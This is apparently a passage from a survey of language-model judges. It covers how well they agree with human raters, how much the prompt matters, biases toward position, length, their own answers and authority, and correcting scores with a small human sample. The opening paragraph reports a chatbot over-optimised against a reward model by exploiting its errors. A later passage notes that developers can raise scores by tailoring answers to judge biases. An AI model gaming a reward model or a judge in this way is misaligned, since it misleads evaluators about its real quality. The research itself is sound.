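Researchers usually train a chatbot on preferences by adjusting it to score highly on a reward model, which approximates those preferences. With human preferences, the chatbot's win rate rose at first and then fell, because past a certain point the chatbot was improving its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, a problem called over-optimisation. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the preferences and the final verdicts, the win rate never fell. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have trained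 for too long and preferred a different training method from the one that worked best with people.

The decline reappeared when the researchers used all 13 annotators and randomly reversed a quarter of the training verdicts. They think human inconsistency makes the reward model worse, and that a simulator has to copy that inconsistency. A judge can match the average person's verdict and still behave quite unlike a group of people, but this is mostly a problem when simulating training with human feedback. GPT-4's consistency could still be useful in a final evaluation, and a chatbot trained on the consistent GPT-4 preferences did better with human raters than one trained on the noisy simulated ones (winning 50% of comparisons against 43%).

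### One judge with many prompts

Agreement figures usually describe one model with one prompt. Thomas and colleagues tried many prompts on the same model and found that changing the wording alone could make it look better or worse than human raters. They used documents from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines. Trained assessors had invented 250 search topics and labelled documents as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to each topic. The researchers took 1,000 documents with each label and asked a Microsoft version of GPT-4 to label them again.

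They wrote 32 prompts by switching five features on or off. Kappa between GPT-4 and the assessors, with the two relevant grades merged, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. The average effects of the features were hard to guess in advance:

| Feature added to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the final label | +0.21 |
| A note on which documents should count as relevant | +0.06 |
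| A longer description of the query | +0.01 |
| A statement that the model is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| A request to simulate five raters in one reply | −0.13 |

The researchers then paraphrased the best prompt 42 times without changing its content. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The original prompt defined the top grade as "highly relevant, very helpful for this query", while a paraphrase that scored 0.72 called it a "great match". Nothing about the paraphrases showed in advance which would do well.

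In earlier studies of similar work, crowd workers who judged TREC documents again had a kappa of between 0.24 and 0.52 with the original assessors. People working in a supervised laboratory reached 0.58, and two groups of trained assessors reached 0.52 with each other on another collection. GPT-4's kappa was lower than nearly all of these with its worst prompt and higher than all of them with its best. Whether a study finds that GPT-4 matches human raters may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

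Two-thirds of the documents in the experiment were relevant to some degree, compared with 6% of the full collection. Kappa could be quite different on a representative sample of the collection, for the same reason as in the safety example above.

Evaluators who have some human labels can choose a good prompt fairly easily. Thomas and colleagues split their 3,000 documents in half at random 1,000 times, chose the best prompt on one half and tested it on the other. It beat the plain prompt every time. The best paraphrase beat the original wording in 989 of 1,000 splits. Without human labels, an evaluator has no good way of knowing whether a prompt is near the top or the bottom of the range.

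### Rankings of whole systems

Judges usually agree with people more when the aim is to rank systems. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, simulated and human evaluation put a range of models and training methods in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the simulated judges overstated the leads of GPT-4 and ChatGPT over an older OpenAI model. GPT-4's answers won 79% of simulated comparisons and 70% of human ones, and ChatGPT's won 61% and 53%.

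On the TREC data, Thomas and colleagues ranked 110 search systems by human labels and again by GPT-4's labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on how they scored the systems. An earlier study on different data found a tau of 0.94 between rankings based on two sets of human assessors. GPT-4's labels were less useful for finding the queries on which search did worst, with a tau of about 0.43. A query's score depends on far fewer labels than a system's score, which averages over 250 queries, so labeling errors have less chance to cancel out.

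A judge can rank models accurately while misgrading many individual answers. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, one of the two simple programs marked an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. Its pi was only 64, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. The small model Mistral 7B had a pi of 66 and a rank correlation of 0.98. Both judges spread their errors fairly evenly across the models. The models were also easier to rank because they varied widely, from small Llama-2 models to GPT-4 Turbo. A high correlation on such a set is weak evidence that a judge could rank five strong chatbots of nearly equal quality.

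### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures establishes how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have labelled.

The evaluator leaves out one rater and compares two candidates, the model and the rater who was left out. For each item, the evaluator checks which candidate agrees with more of the remaining raters. If they do equally well, both get credit. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the left-out rater, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. The model beats this rater if

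$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. The evaluator repeats this for every rater, adjusts for having run several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the model does better than a rater on 15 of 100 items, the rater does better on 20, and they do equally well on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85, so the model did slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.2, the model passes the test against this rater. The test statistic is about −2.5, and a value this low would occur less than 1% of the time if the model were really 0.2 behind. With an allowance of 0.1, the model would not pass on the same data.

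A model that passes the test is therefore probably not much worse than a person, though it may not be as good. Calderon and colleagues allowed a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. This makes economic sense, but it gives models the most leeway on the tasks where errors may matter most. A hospital, for example, might want the smallest margin for experts.

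The study tested six models on ten sets of human labels, at first without giving the models any examples. Two could not process images, so only the other four did the tasks with images.

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings from restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment towards parts of a restaurant's service | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Yes-or-no questions about climate articles | Skilled | 5 of 6 |
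| Scoring features of skin lesions in images | Skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |

GPT-4o passed on six of the ten tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five. Several of these tasks involve labelling ordinary text or images, and the models did best on those with fairly definite answers. Adding four worked examples to the prompt enabled two models to pass on summaries. Calderon and colleagues think the examples taught the models how people used the scale. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases.

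The failure on MT-Bench is surprising, given how well GPT-4 had done there two years earlier. GPT-4o, a later model, matched the majority of raters on 68% of the items, while pairs of raters agreed on 66%. But this set included only three raters, who each rated about 82 items. Most items had just two ratings, so when the test left out one rater, it usually had only one other person to compare with. The result is inconclusive and doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than the raters. It also shows that the usual human labels can establish little, even on a benchmark researchers have used for years to justify model judges.

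### Results from 2026

Two studies from 2026 show how widely results can still differ. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, by Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 162 people worked with chatbots on images, job application messages and humorous acronyms. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored the finished work against rubrics. On a sample that people also scored, GPT-5's scores correlated with the human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other.

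The same study used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to sort participants' messages into orders and attempts at collaboration. Morabito and colleagues describe its agreement with people as fair, and people's agreement with each other as moderate. The study therefore had one judge at about the human level and another below it, and the team would have learned little about the second by checking only the first.

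In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found much weaker agreement. Nine people and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. Llama's scores correlated with the human average at 0.275, and Qwen's at 0.340. Llama's scores differed from the human average by 28 points on average, and Qwen's by 19. Both models were very consistent with themselves, with Llama giving exactly the same score three times in a row for 97% of answers and Qwen for 92%.

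This study shows clearly that repeating a judgement can't reveal whether it is right. It is weaker evidence about model judges in general, because both judges were old and small by 2026 and the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which often writes badly. A correlation of 0.967 is also far higher than people usually reach on open-ended answers, so the task or the raters may have been unusual.

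Tiwari also cites JUDGE-BENCH, a comparison by Bavaresco and colleagues that covered 20 language tasks and was much larger than the previous two studies. It too found that agreement with people varied substantially, depending on the model, the task and the quality being assessed. Results on similar tasks can help an evaluator predict whether a judge will work on a new one, but the evaluator still has to check.

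### Tasks on which agreement is high

How much people agree with each other seems to be the best single guide to how often a model judge will agree with them. Calderon and colleagues report human agreement on five tasks with fixed labels. The table compares these figures with the highest model accuracy on each task, measured as agreement with the majority of raters.

| Task | Two people agree | Best model matches the majority |
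|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 33% | 39% |
| MT-Bench conversations | 66% | 68% |
| Emotional support | 69% | 63% |
| Climate articles | 79% | 80% |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 86% | 91% |

The pattern is fairly strong, even though the columns measure slightly different things and the tasks have different numbers of labels (16 for word relationships, three for most of the others). Some of it is unavoidable, because no judge can agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. Clear tasks also tend to have clear instructions, which help both models and people.

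Even when people agree with each other, a model judge may not agree with them, because it also has to be capable of the task. People agreed almost perfectly on trivia answers and on the GPT-2 answers, but small judges still did badly on both. On skin lesions, all the models passed the alternative annotator test for features involving colour, such as a bluish glow, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In judging emotional support, they all passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities. The qualities they struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation. These differences would not have been visible in an overall score.

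Vague requests make agreement harder. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) studied about 5,100 votes from Search Arena, where people compare two chatbots that can search the web. GPT-4.1 listed the facts a good answer should contain, checked which ones each answer included, and gave the win to the answer that covered more. This is closer to grading with a rubric than giving an overall verdict. When a person had chosen a winner, GPT-4.1's fact scores chose the same one about 54% of the time. In the other cases, the scores were too close to call or favoured the other answer.

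The higher-scoring chatbot lost the user's vote on 19% of ambiguous queries, 18% of queries with several parts and 14% of queries that needed reasoning. One ambiguous query was just "Potatoes". One chatbot wrote about the history and nutritional value of potatoes and scored higher on facts. The user preferred the other chatbot's answer, which covered varieties and cooking methods, but no judge could have known that the user wanted to cook. The differences between types of query were not large, and the rate also varied by language, from 13% in French to 20% in German.

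The difference in quality between the systems being compared probably affects agreement at least as much as the type of question does. On MT-Bench, agreement rose from about 70% to nearly 100% as that difference grew. A judge that does well when requests are clear, criteria are definite and the systems differ widely in quality may therefore do much worse when a developer compares two good answers to a vague request.

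### Human agreement as a ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement between two people as the most that a model judge could achieve. This is wrong even if people's preferences are the only standard. Suppose that a share $p$ of all raters prefers answer A, where $p$ is more than half. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both prefer A or both prefer B:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

A judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random rater with probability $p$, the share of raters in the majority. Two random raters agree less often, unless the raters are unanimous, because either of them may hold the minority opinion. If 90% of people prefer A, the judge agrees with a random rater 90% of the time, while two random raters agree 82% of the time.

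The first-turn figures from MT-Bench are close to this example. On clear wins, two raters agreed 81% of the time, a rater agreed with the majority 90% of the time, and GPT-4 reached 85%. With ties included, the figures were 63%, 81% and 66%. Zheng and colleagues point out that a rater's agreement with the majority is the real upper limit for GPT-4. In both cases, GPT-4 exceeded the supposed human ceiling, which is the agreement between two raters, but stayed below the real limit. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still make many avoidable mistakes.

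Judges can also be more accurate than human raters when there is a better standard than the raters' own opinions. In web search, the person who typed the query knows what they wanted. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Thomas and colleagues collected preferences from such searchers and tested how well others could predict them. Compared with typical crowd workers, the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate, Microsoft employees 24% and GPT-4 28%. So when GPT-4 and a crowd worker disagreed, the worker was often wrong. The comparison may slightly favor GPT-4 because Microsoft selected the model's prompt for agreement with searchers, although the company had also trained and supervised its best crowd workers. Outsiders can't check the results because the data is private.

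Human ratings can also depend on what raters are told beforehand. Before participants began work, Morabito and colleagues showed them a description of the chatbot, which for many of them overstated or understated its abilities. Those who read the overstated description rated the chatbot as more intelligent than those who read the understated one (5.5 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, although the description had no effect on the quality of participants' work.

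Morabito and colleagues argue that public leaderboards based on users' votes have the same weakness. That seems too strong for Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until after the vote, but more plausible for surveys of people who know which product they are using. The evidence that participants' impressions were misleading also depends partly on a model judge, because GPT-5 scored the quality of their work.

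## Known biases of model judges

A bias pushes a judge's verdicts in the same direction, so averaging over many answers does not remove it. Researchers can test for most biases by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. Self-preference is harder to test because researchers cannot change who wrote an answer while keeping the answer the same.

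### Position

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias with pairs of answers that were nearly the same. GPT-3.5 answered each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, with some randomness in its wording. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First answer both times | Second answer both times | Unreadable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
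| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 so often chose whichever answer came first that they picked the same answer less than half the time when the order of the answers was swapped, which is worse than flipping a coin. Claude-v1 was also partly reacting to the name "Assistant A", which the prompt gave to the first answer's author. With the names changed, Claude-v1 kept its verdict 56.2% of the time and leaned towards the second answer instead.

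This was a harsh test, because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. Position mattered less when one answer was clearly better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers swapped positions in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were close in quality, and in 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Its verdicts were also more consistent on maths and coding questions (86%) than on writing (42%) or humanities (36%) questions.

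The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, but this leaves fewer usable verdicts when the judge is biased. On the Chatbot Arena votes, when both the judge and the voter picked a winner, GPT-3.5 agreed with the voter 83% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-4 87%. But Claude and the voter both picked a winner in only 1,475 of about 3,060 comparisons, compared with 1,944 for GPT-4.

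Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but it also raised the price per call and left GPT-4's agreement with people about the same. GPT-3.5 became slightly more consistent, but it switched from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

Later evidence suggests that position bias persisted beyond these judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had judges compare news summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and a small Llama 2 model's 89%. In 2025, Salinas and colleagues got a gain from averaging over both orders, which also suggests position bias. Some of that gain may have come from averaging two calls, however, which reduces random error even in a judge without position bias. Some current judges probably still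 have the bias, but it is unclear how strong it is in the best models of 2026.

People have position biases too. Zheng and colleagues cite older research on multiple-choice questions and other decisions. That research did not involve chatbot answers, so it cannot show whether people or models are more biased when comparing those answers.

### Length

To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then inserted the new version before the original, so that the answer made every point in the list twice. A judge failed the test if it preferred the padded answer.

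GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the answer padded with paraphrased repetition in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%). On a question about how cells use DNA to make proteins, GPT-3.5 praised the padded answer for its "more comprehensive explanation", but GPT-4 noticed the repetition and chose the shorter answer. All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

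Such obvious padding is rare in practice. More often, one chatbot simply writes at greater length than another, and an evaluator wants to know how much of its win rate comes from that. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto (2024), who had also worked on AlpacaFarm, addressed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The researchers fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ to the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

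$$P = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term, $\theta_m$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The second term applies the tanh function to the difference in length between the two answers, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. Tanh flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from additional length. The third term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. This estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

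Suppose a chatbot is exactly as good as the baseline ($\theta_m = 0$) and its $\phi_m$ is 0.8. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the chatbot wins about 65% of comparisons. Without the length term, it would win 50%.

Correcting for verbosity bias made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Before the correction, asking the same GPT-4 model to be brief or wordy moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Because the correlation was already high, verbosity bias had probably distorted the scores of a few wordy or terse models more than the overall ranking.

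Correcting for length can also remove useful information, because longer answers are sometimes better. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 5,364 answers that trained people had also scored. Both the models and the people gave longer answers higher scores, and the association between length and the models' scores effectively disappeared once the researchers accounted for the human scores. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this is some evidence that verbosity bias is smaller in later models than the 2023 test suggests, at least when judges score answers one at a time on specific qualities.

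People may also be biased toward longer answers. In tests by Salinas and colleagues, always choosing the longer answer matched Chatbot Arena voters' choices more often than guessing did. The longer answers may have been more useful, or their length may have impressed the voters.

### Self-preference and real quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. If GPT-4 writes better answers than LLaMA-13B, a fair judge should prefer GPT-4's, even if that judge is GPT-4. Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's helps separate bias from fair preference, but it isn't enough. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. Both judges also favoured some other models, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether self-preference existed.

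Panickssery and colleagues found one way to work without human scores. Suppose GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare the same two summaries, one written by each model. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better, a judge with the same standards should give Llama 2's a 30% chance. If Llama 2 instead gives its own summary 50%, the two figures add up to 120%, so the judges can't both be right. On average, the figures for each pair of judges added up to more than 100%. This method can't identify which judge is at fault, or rule out that each model simply judges summaries by its own standards.

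The researchers then tested whether the judges favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

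These results fit the idea that models favor their own output because they recognize it, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. Their study also lacked an independent measure of which summaries were better, so later researchers turned to questions with checkable answers.

### Self-preference on checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual knowledge and programming tasks. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, preferred its own maths answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time, so most of its self-preference was legitimate.

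The judge did much worse when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, still choosing its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger judges gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were generally more likely to prefer it to the right answer.

This could be self-preference, or it could simply be ignorance. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and its wrong answer will look right whoever wrote it. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a comparison in which the judge had nothing of its own to prefer. They took a question that the judge had got wrong and found another model that had also got it wrong. The judge compared each wrong answer with the same correct one. Let $s_J(x, o, o_R)$ be the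 probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $o$ to the correct answer $o_R$ on question $x$. The self-preference on that question is then

$$s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own wrong answer and $o_K$ is the other model's.

The table gives some of the results. MATH500 is a set of maths problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For the news summaries, GPT-5 decided which was better, so the "wrong" summary is the one GPT-5 judged worse.

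| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
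| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across all 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty about the answers accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

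On MMLU, the remaining bias rose with every increase in size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points to 19.3. This is worrying because evaluators usually want the strongest judge they can afford. However, strong models make few mistakes to study, and the two Qwen2.5-72B figures come from only 20 maths questions and 50 knowledge questions. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, but Llama 4 Scout, one of the newer ones, also had a bias of 6.5 points on a reading test.

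The two studies disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at greater length. Part of that improvement may come from judges understanding the question better, which would help them reject wrong answers in general. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step had inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models favored their own answers more.

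### Self-preference in open-ended answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so researchers need another estimate of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats a "gold" judgement as the answer's true quality and subtracts it from the score the judge gave its own answer. This method is simple, but a judge that scores every answer generously will appear to favour itself.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing how a judge scored its own answers with how it scored other models' answers of the same quality. Three people scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. Leaving out a few terms, the regression is

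$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta S + \gamma \cdot \text{own} + \lambda \cdot \text{family}$$

Here $S$ is the average human score, $\delta$ is the judge's general leniency and $\beta$ is how closely its scores follow human scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a related model did. In the researchers' example, $\beta$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and $\delta$ is 0. If two answers each have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.4 and its own 0.65, a self-preference of 0.25.

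The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly because it judged them unfaithful to the text it had been given. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, favoured Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias.

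These effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference, so a judge from either company could rank the wrong model first. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because human scores are an imperfect measure of quality. If a judge's own answers are better in ways that the raters missed, its correct preference will appear as bias in the regression. The results were similar when other models' scores replaced the human ones, though those models could have missed the same strengths.

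Evidence from 2026 judges is limited. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) used five judges, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, to score two small models that coached dental hygiene students. No judge met the criterion for favouring models from its own family. This does not show that the bias has gone, because the study compared only two coaching models, no dental expert graded their answers, and the researchers flagged a bias only if it was statistically clear.

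The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than any of the systems under test. When the systems come from all the major developers, a panel of judges from several families can spread the bias across them. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the scores, which requires some human ratings.

### Labels that name the author

Self-preference could come from the text itself or from a judge's belief about who wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having judges score selections made by models, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. After the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's severity, a small bias against the judges' own selections remained.

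The bias returned when they added labels. Judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had made them. The labels did not name a model. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar effect on one of their two sets of news articles, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. On the other set, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

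People also react to what they are told about a system, as Morabito and colleagues found when they gave people misleading descriptions of a chatbot. The more a description exaggerated or understated the chatbot's abilities, the more people revised their ratings after using it. The change depended on whether the chatbot had met their expectations and on how confident they felt, but the quality of the finished work did not predict it. Evaluators should therefore hide the name of the system that wrote an answer from both human and model raters. This may not be enough if the chatbot names its developer in the answer, as chatbots sometimes do.

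Even when names are hidden, the writing still contains clues to its author. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite a finding by Stureborg and others that judges tend to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, and the writing of models trained on similar text may be too. This could produce self-preference and family bias even if the judge doesn't recognize the author. *Beyond the Surface* found that the style of an answer and the data used in a judge's later training both affect self-preference.

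### Errors in grading mathematics

A judge may accept a wrong solution even to a problem it can solve. GPT-4 accepted a wrong maths answer in 14 of 20 judgements with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when given a reference answer.

In these failures, the judge often copied a mistake from an answer it was grading. One question asked how many integers satisfy $|x + 5| < 10$. There are 19, from −14 to 4. One chatbot answered 19 without showing any working, and the other gave a full page of working that ended in 20. The researchers had told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading, but it reproduced the second chatbot's working, including the miscount, and declared 20 correct. Given only the question, it answered 19. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on an easy logic puzzle about fruit prices. It accepted the wrong answer that both chatbots had given, although it solved the puzzle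 correctly on its own.

This weakness should shrink as models become better at maths. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between judges' accuracy on MATH500 and their own ability to solve the problems. However, in Lail and Markham's 2026 test on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.4 with the standard prompt still put the good answer first on only 61% of maths questions. That figure is not comparable with the 2023 one because the judge's task was different.

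Human raters need help with maths too. Zheng and colleagues let the people rating MT-Bench see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions, so giving a model judge one is a fair comparison as well as a good precaution.

### Leniency

A judge is lenient if it tends to approve an answer when it is unsure. Thakur and colleagues estimated this tendency on their trivia questions with a simple probability model, in which a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability $P_+$, regardless of the answer. A judge with no leaning would have a $P_+$ of 0.5.

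| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. A judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $(1 - P_c) \times P_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $(1 - P_c) \times (1 - P_+)$. Most judges were lenient, but JudgeLM-7B was strict.

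Leniency helps weak systems most because they give more wrong answers that a judge can mark as correct. Suppose one chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly and another 50%. Llama-2 70B would give them scores of about 93% and 67%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 26. The ranking would stay the same, but an evaluator deciding whether the weaker chatbot was good enough to use would see a score about 17 points too high.

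The estimates rely on a very simple model of judging. Thakur and colleagues also report that the judges closest to people tended to wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accepted, which does not fit well with strong leniency in those judges. The evidence of leniency is clearer for weaker judges and for certain kinds of answer. Among answers that human raters had marked wrong, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing. It rejected just 34% of those that gave only part of the required answer, such as a king's name without his number, and Llama-3 70B rejected 23%.

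Some judges also accepted irrelevant answers. When the researchers answered every trivia question with "Yes" or "Sure", Llama-2 70B marked many of the answers correct. They suspect that a judge given an irrelevant reply may grade the reference answer in its prompt instead of the reply. All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may well be stricter.

More detailed instructions helped only the best judges. Thakur and colleagues tried prompts of 45 to 301 tokens and found that detailed guidelines with examples slightly improved those judges' agreement with people but reduced the other judges' agreement, perhaps because the weaker models could not follow so many instructions at once. An evaluator can check for leniency with little effort by including some answers known to be wrong, especially incomplete ones.

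### Style and cited authority

Model judges can also score an answer higher for polished writing, attractive formatting or a reference to an expert, even when these do not make it more accurate. Researchers isolate this effect by altering an existing answer, for example by adding a citation that does not support the point. If the score rises, the judge is responding to the appearance of authority.

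*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) found that authority and style biases were common in both model judges and human raters, and that both often overlooked false information. Replacing the model with a person would therefore not remove the problem. Because these biases are fairly predictable, developers can also raise a system's scores by tailoring its answers to them.

Style bias is harder to correct for than position bias because style is sometimes part of quality. Clear headings can make instructions easier to follow, and a genuine citation lets the reader check a claim. Testing how a judge responds to plainly irrelevant or invented citations is easier, since a good judge should give no credit for them.

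## Correcting a model judge with a small human sample

An evaluator can correct a judge's bias without knowing its cause. People label some of the items the judge scored, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's score by the average difference between their labels and the judge's. The judge saves more human work when this correction needs fewer human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

The usual way to correct a model judge with a small human sample comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), which deals with machine-learning predictions of any kind. For averages, the method matches an estimator that survey statisticians had long used. An evaluator could use it to estimate what share of a chatbot's replies people would approve.

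1. The judge labels a large number of replies. Say it approves 66% of 10,000.
2. People label another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge labels these too. Say people approve 59% of them and the judge 65%.
3. The evaluator adds the average human-minus-judge difference, −6 points, to the judge's 66%. The estimate is 60%.

As a formula, this is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_N + (\bar{h}_n - \bar{f}_n)$$

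where $\bar{f}_N$ is the judge's average on the $N$ replies that only it labelled, and $\bar{h}_n$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the human and judge averages on the $n$ replies that both labelled. The judge's bias is in both $\bar{f}_N$ and $\bar{f}_n$, so on average it cancels. A judge that approved everything would add 100% and subtract 100%, leaving only the human average.

The variance of the estimate is

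$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{h-f}^2}{n}$$

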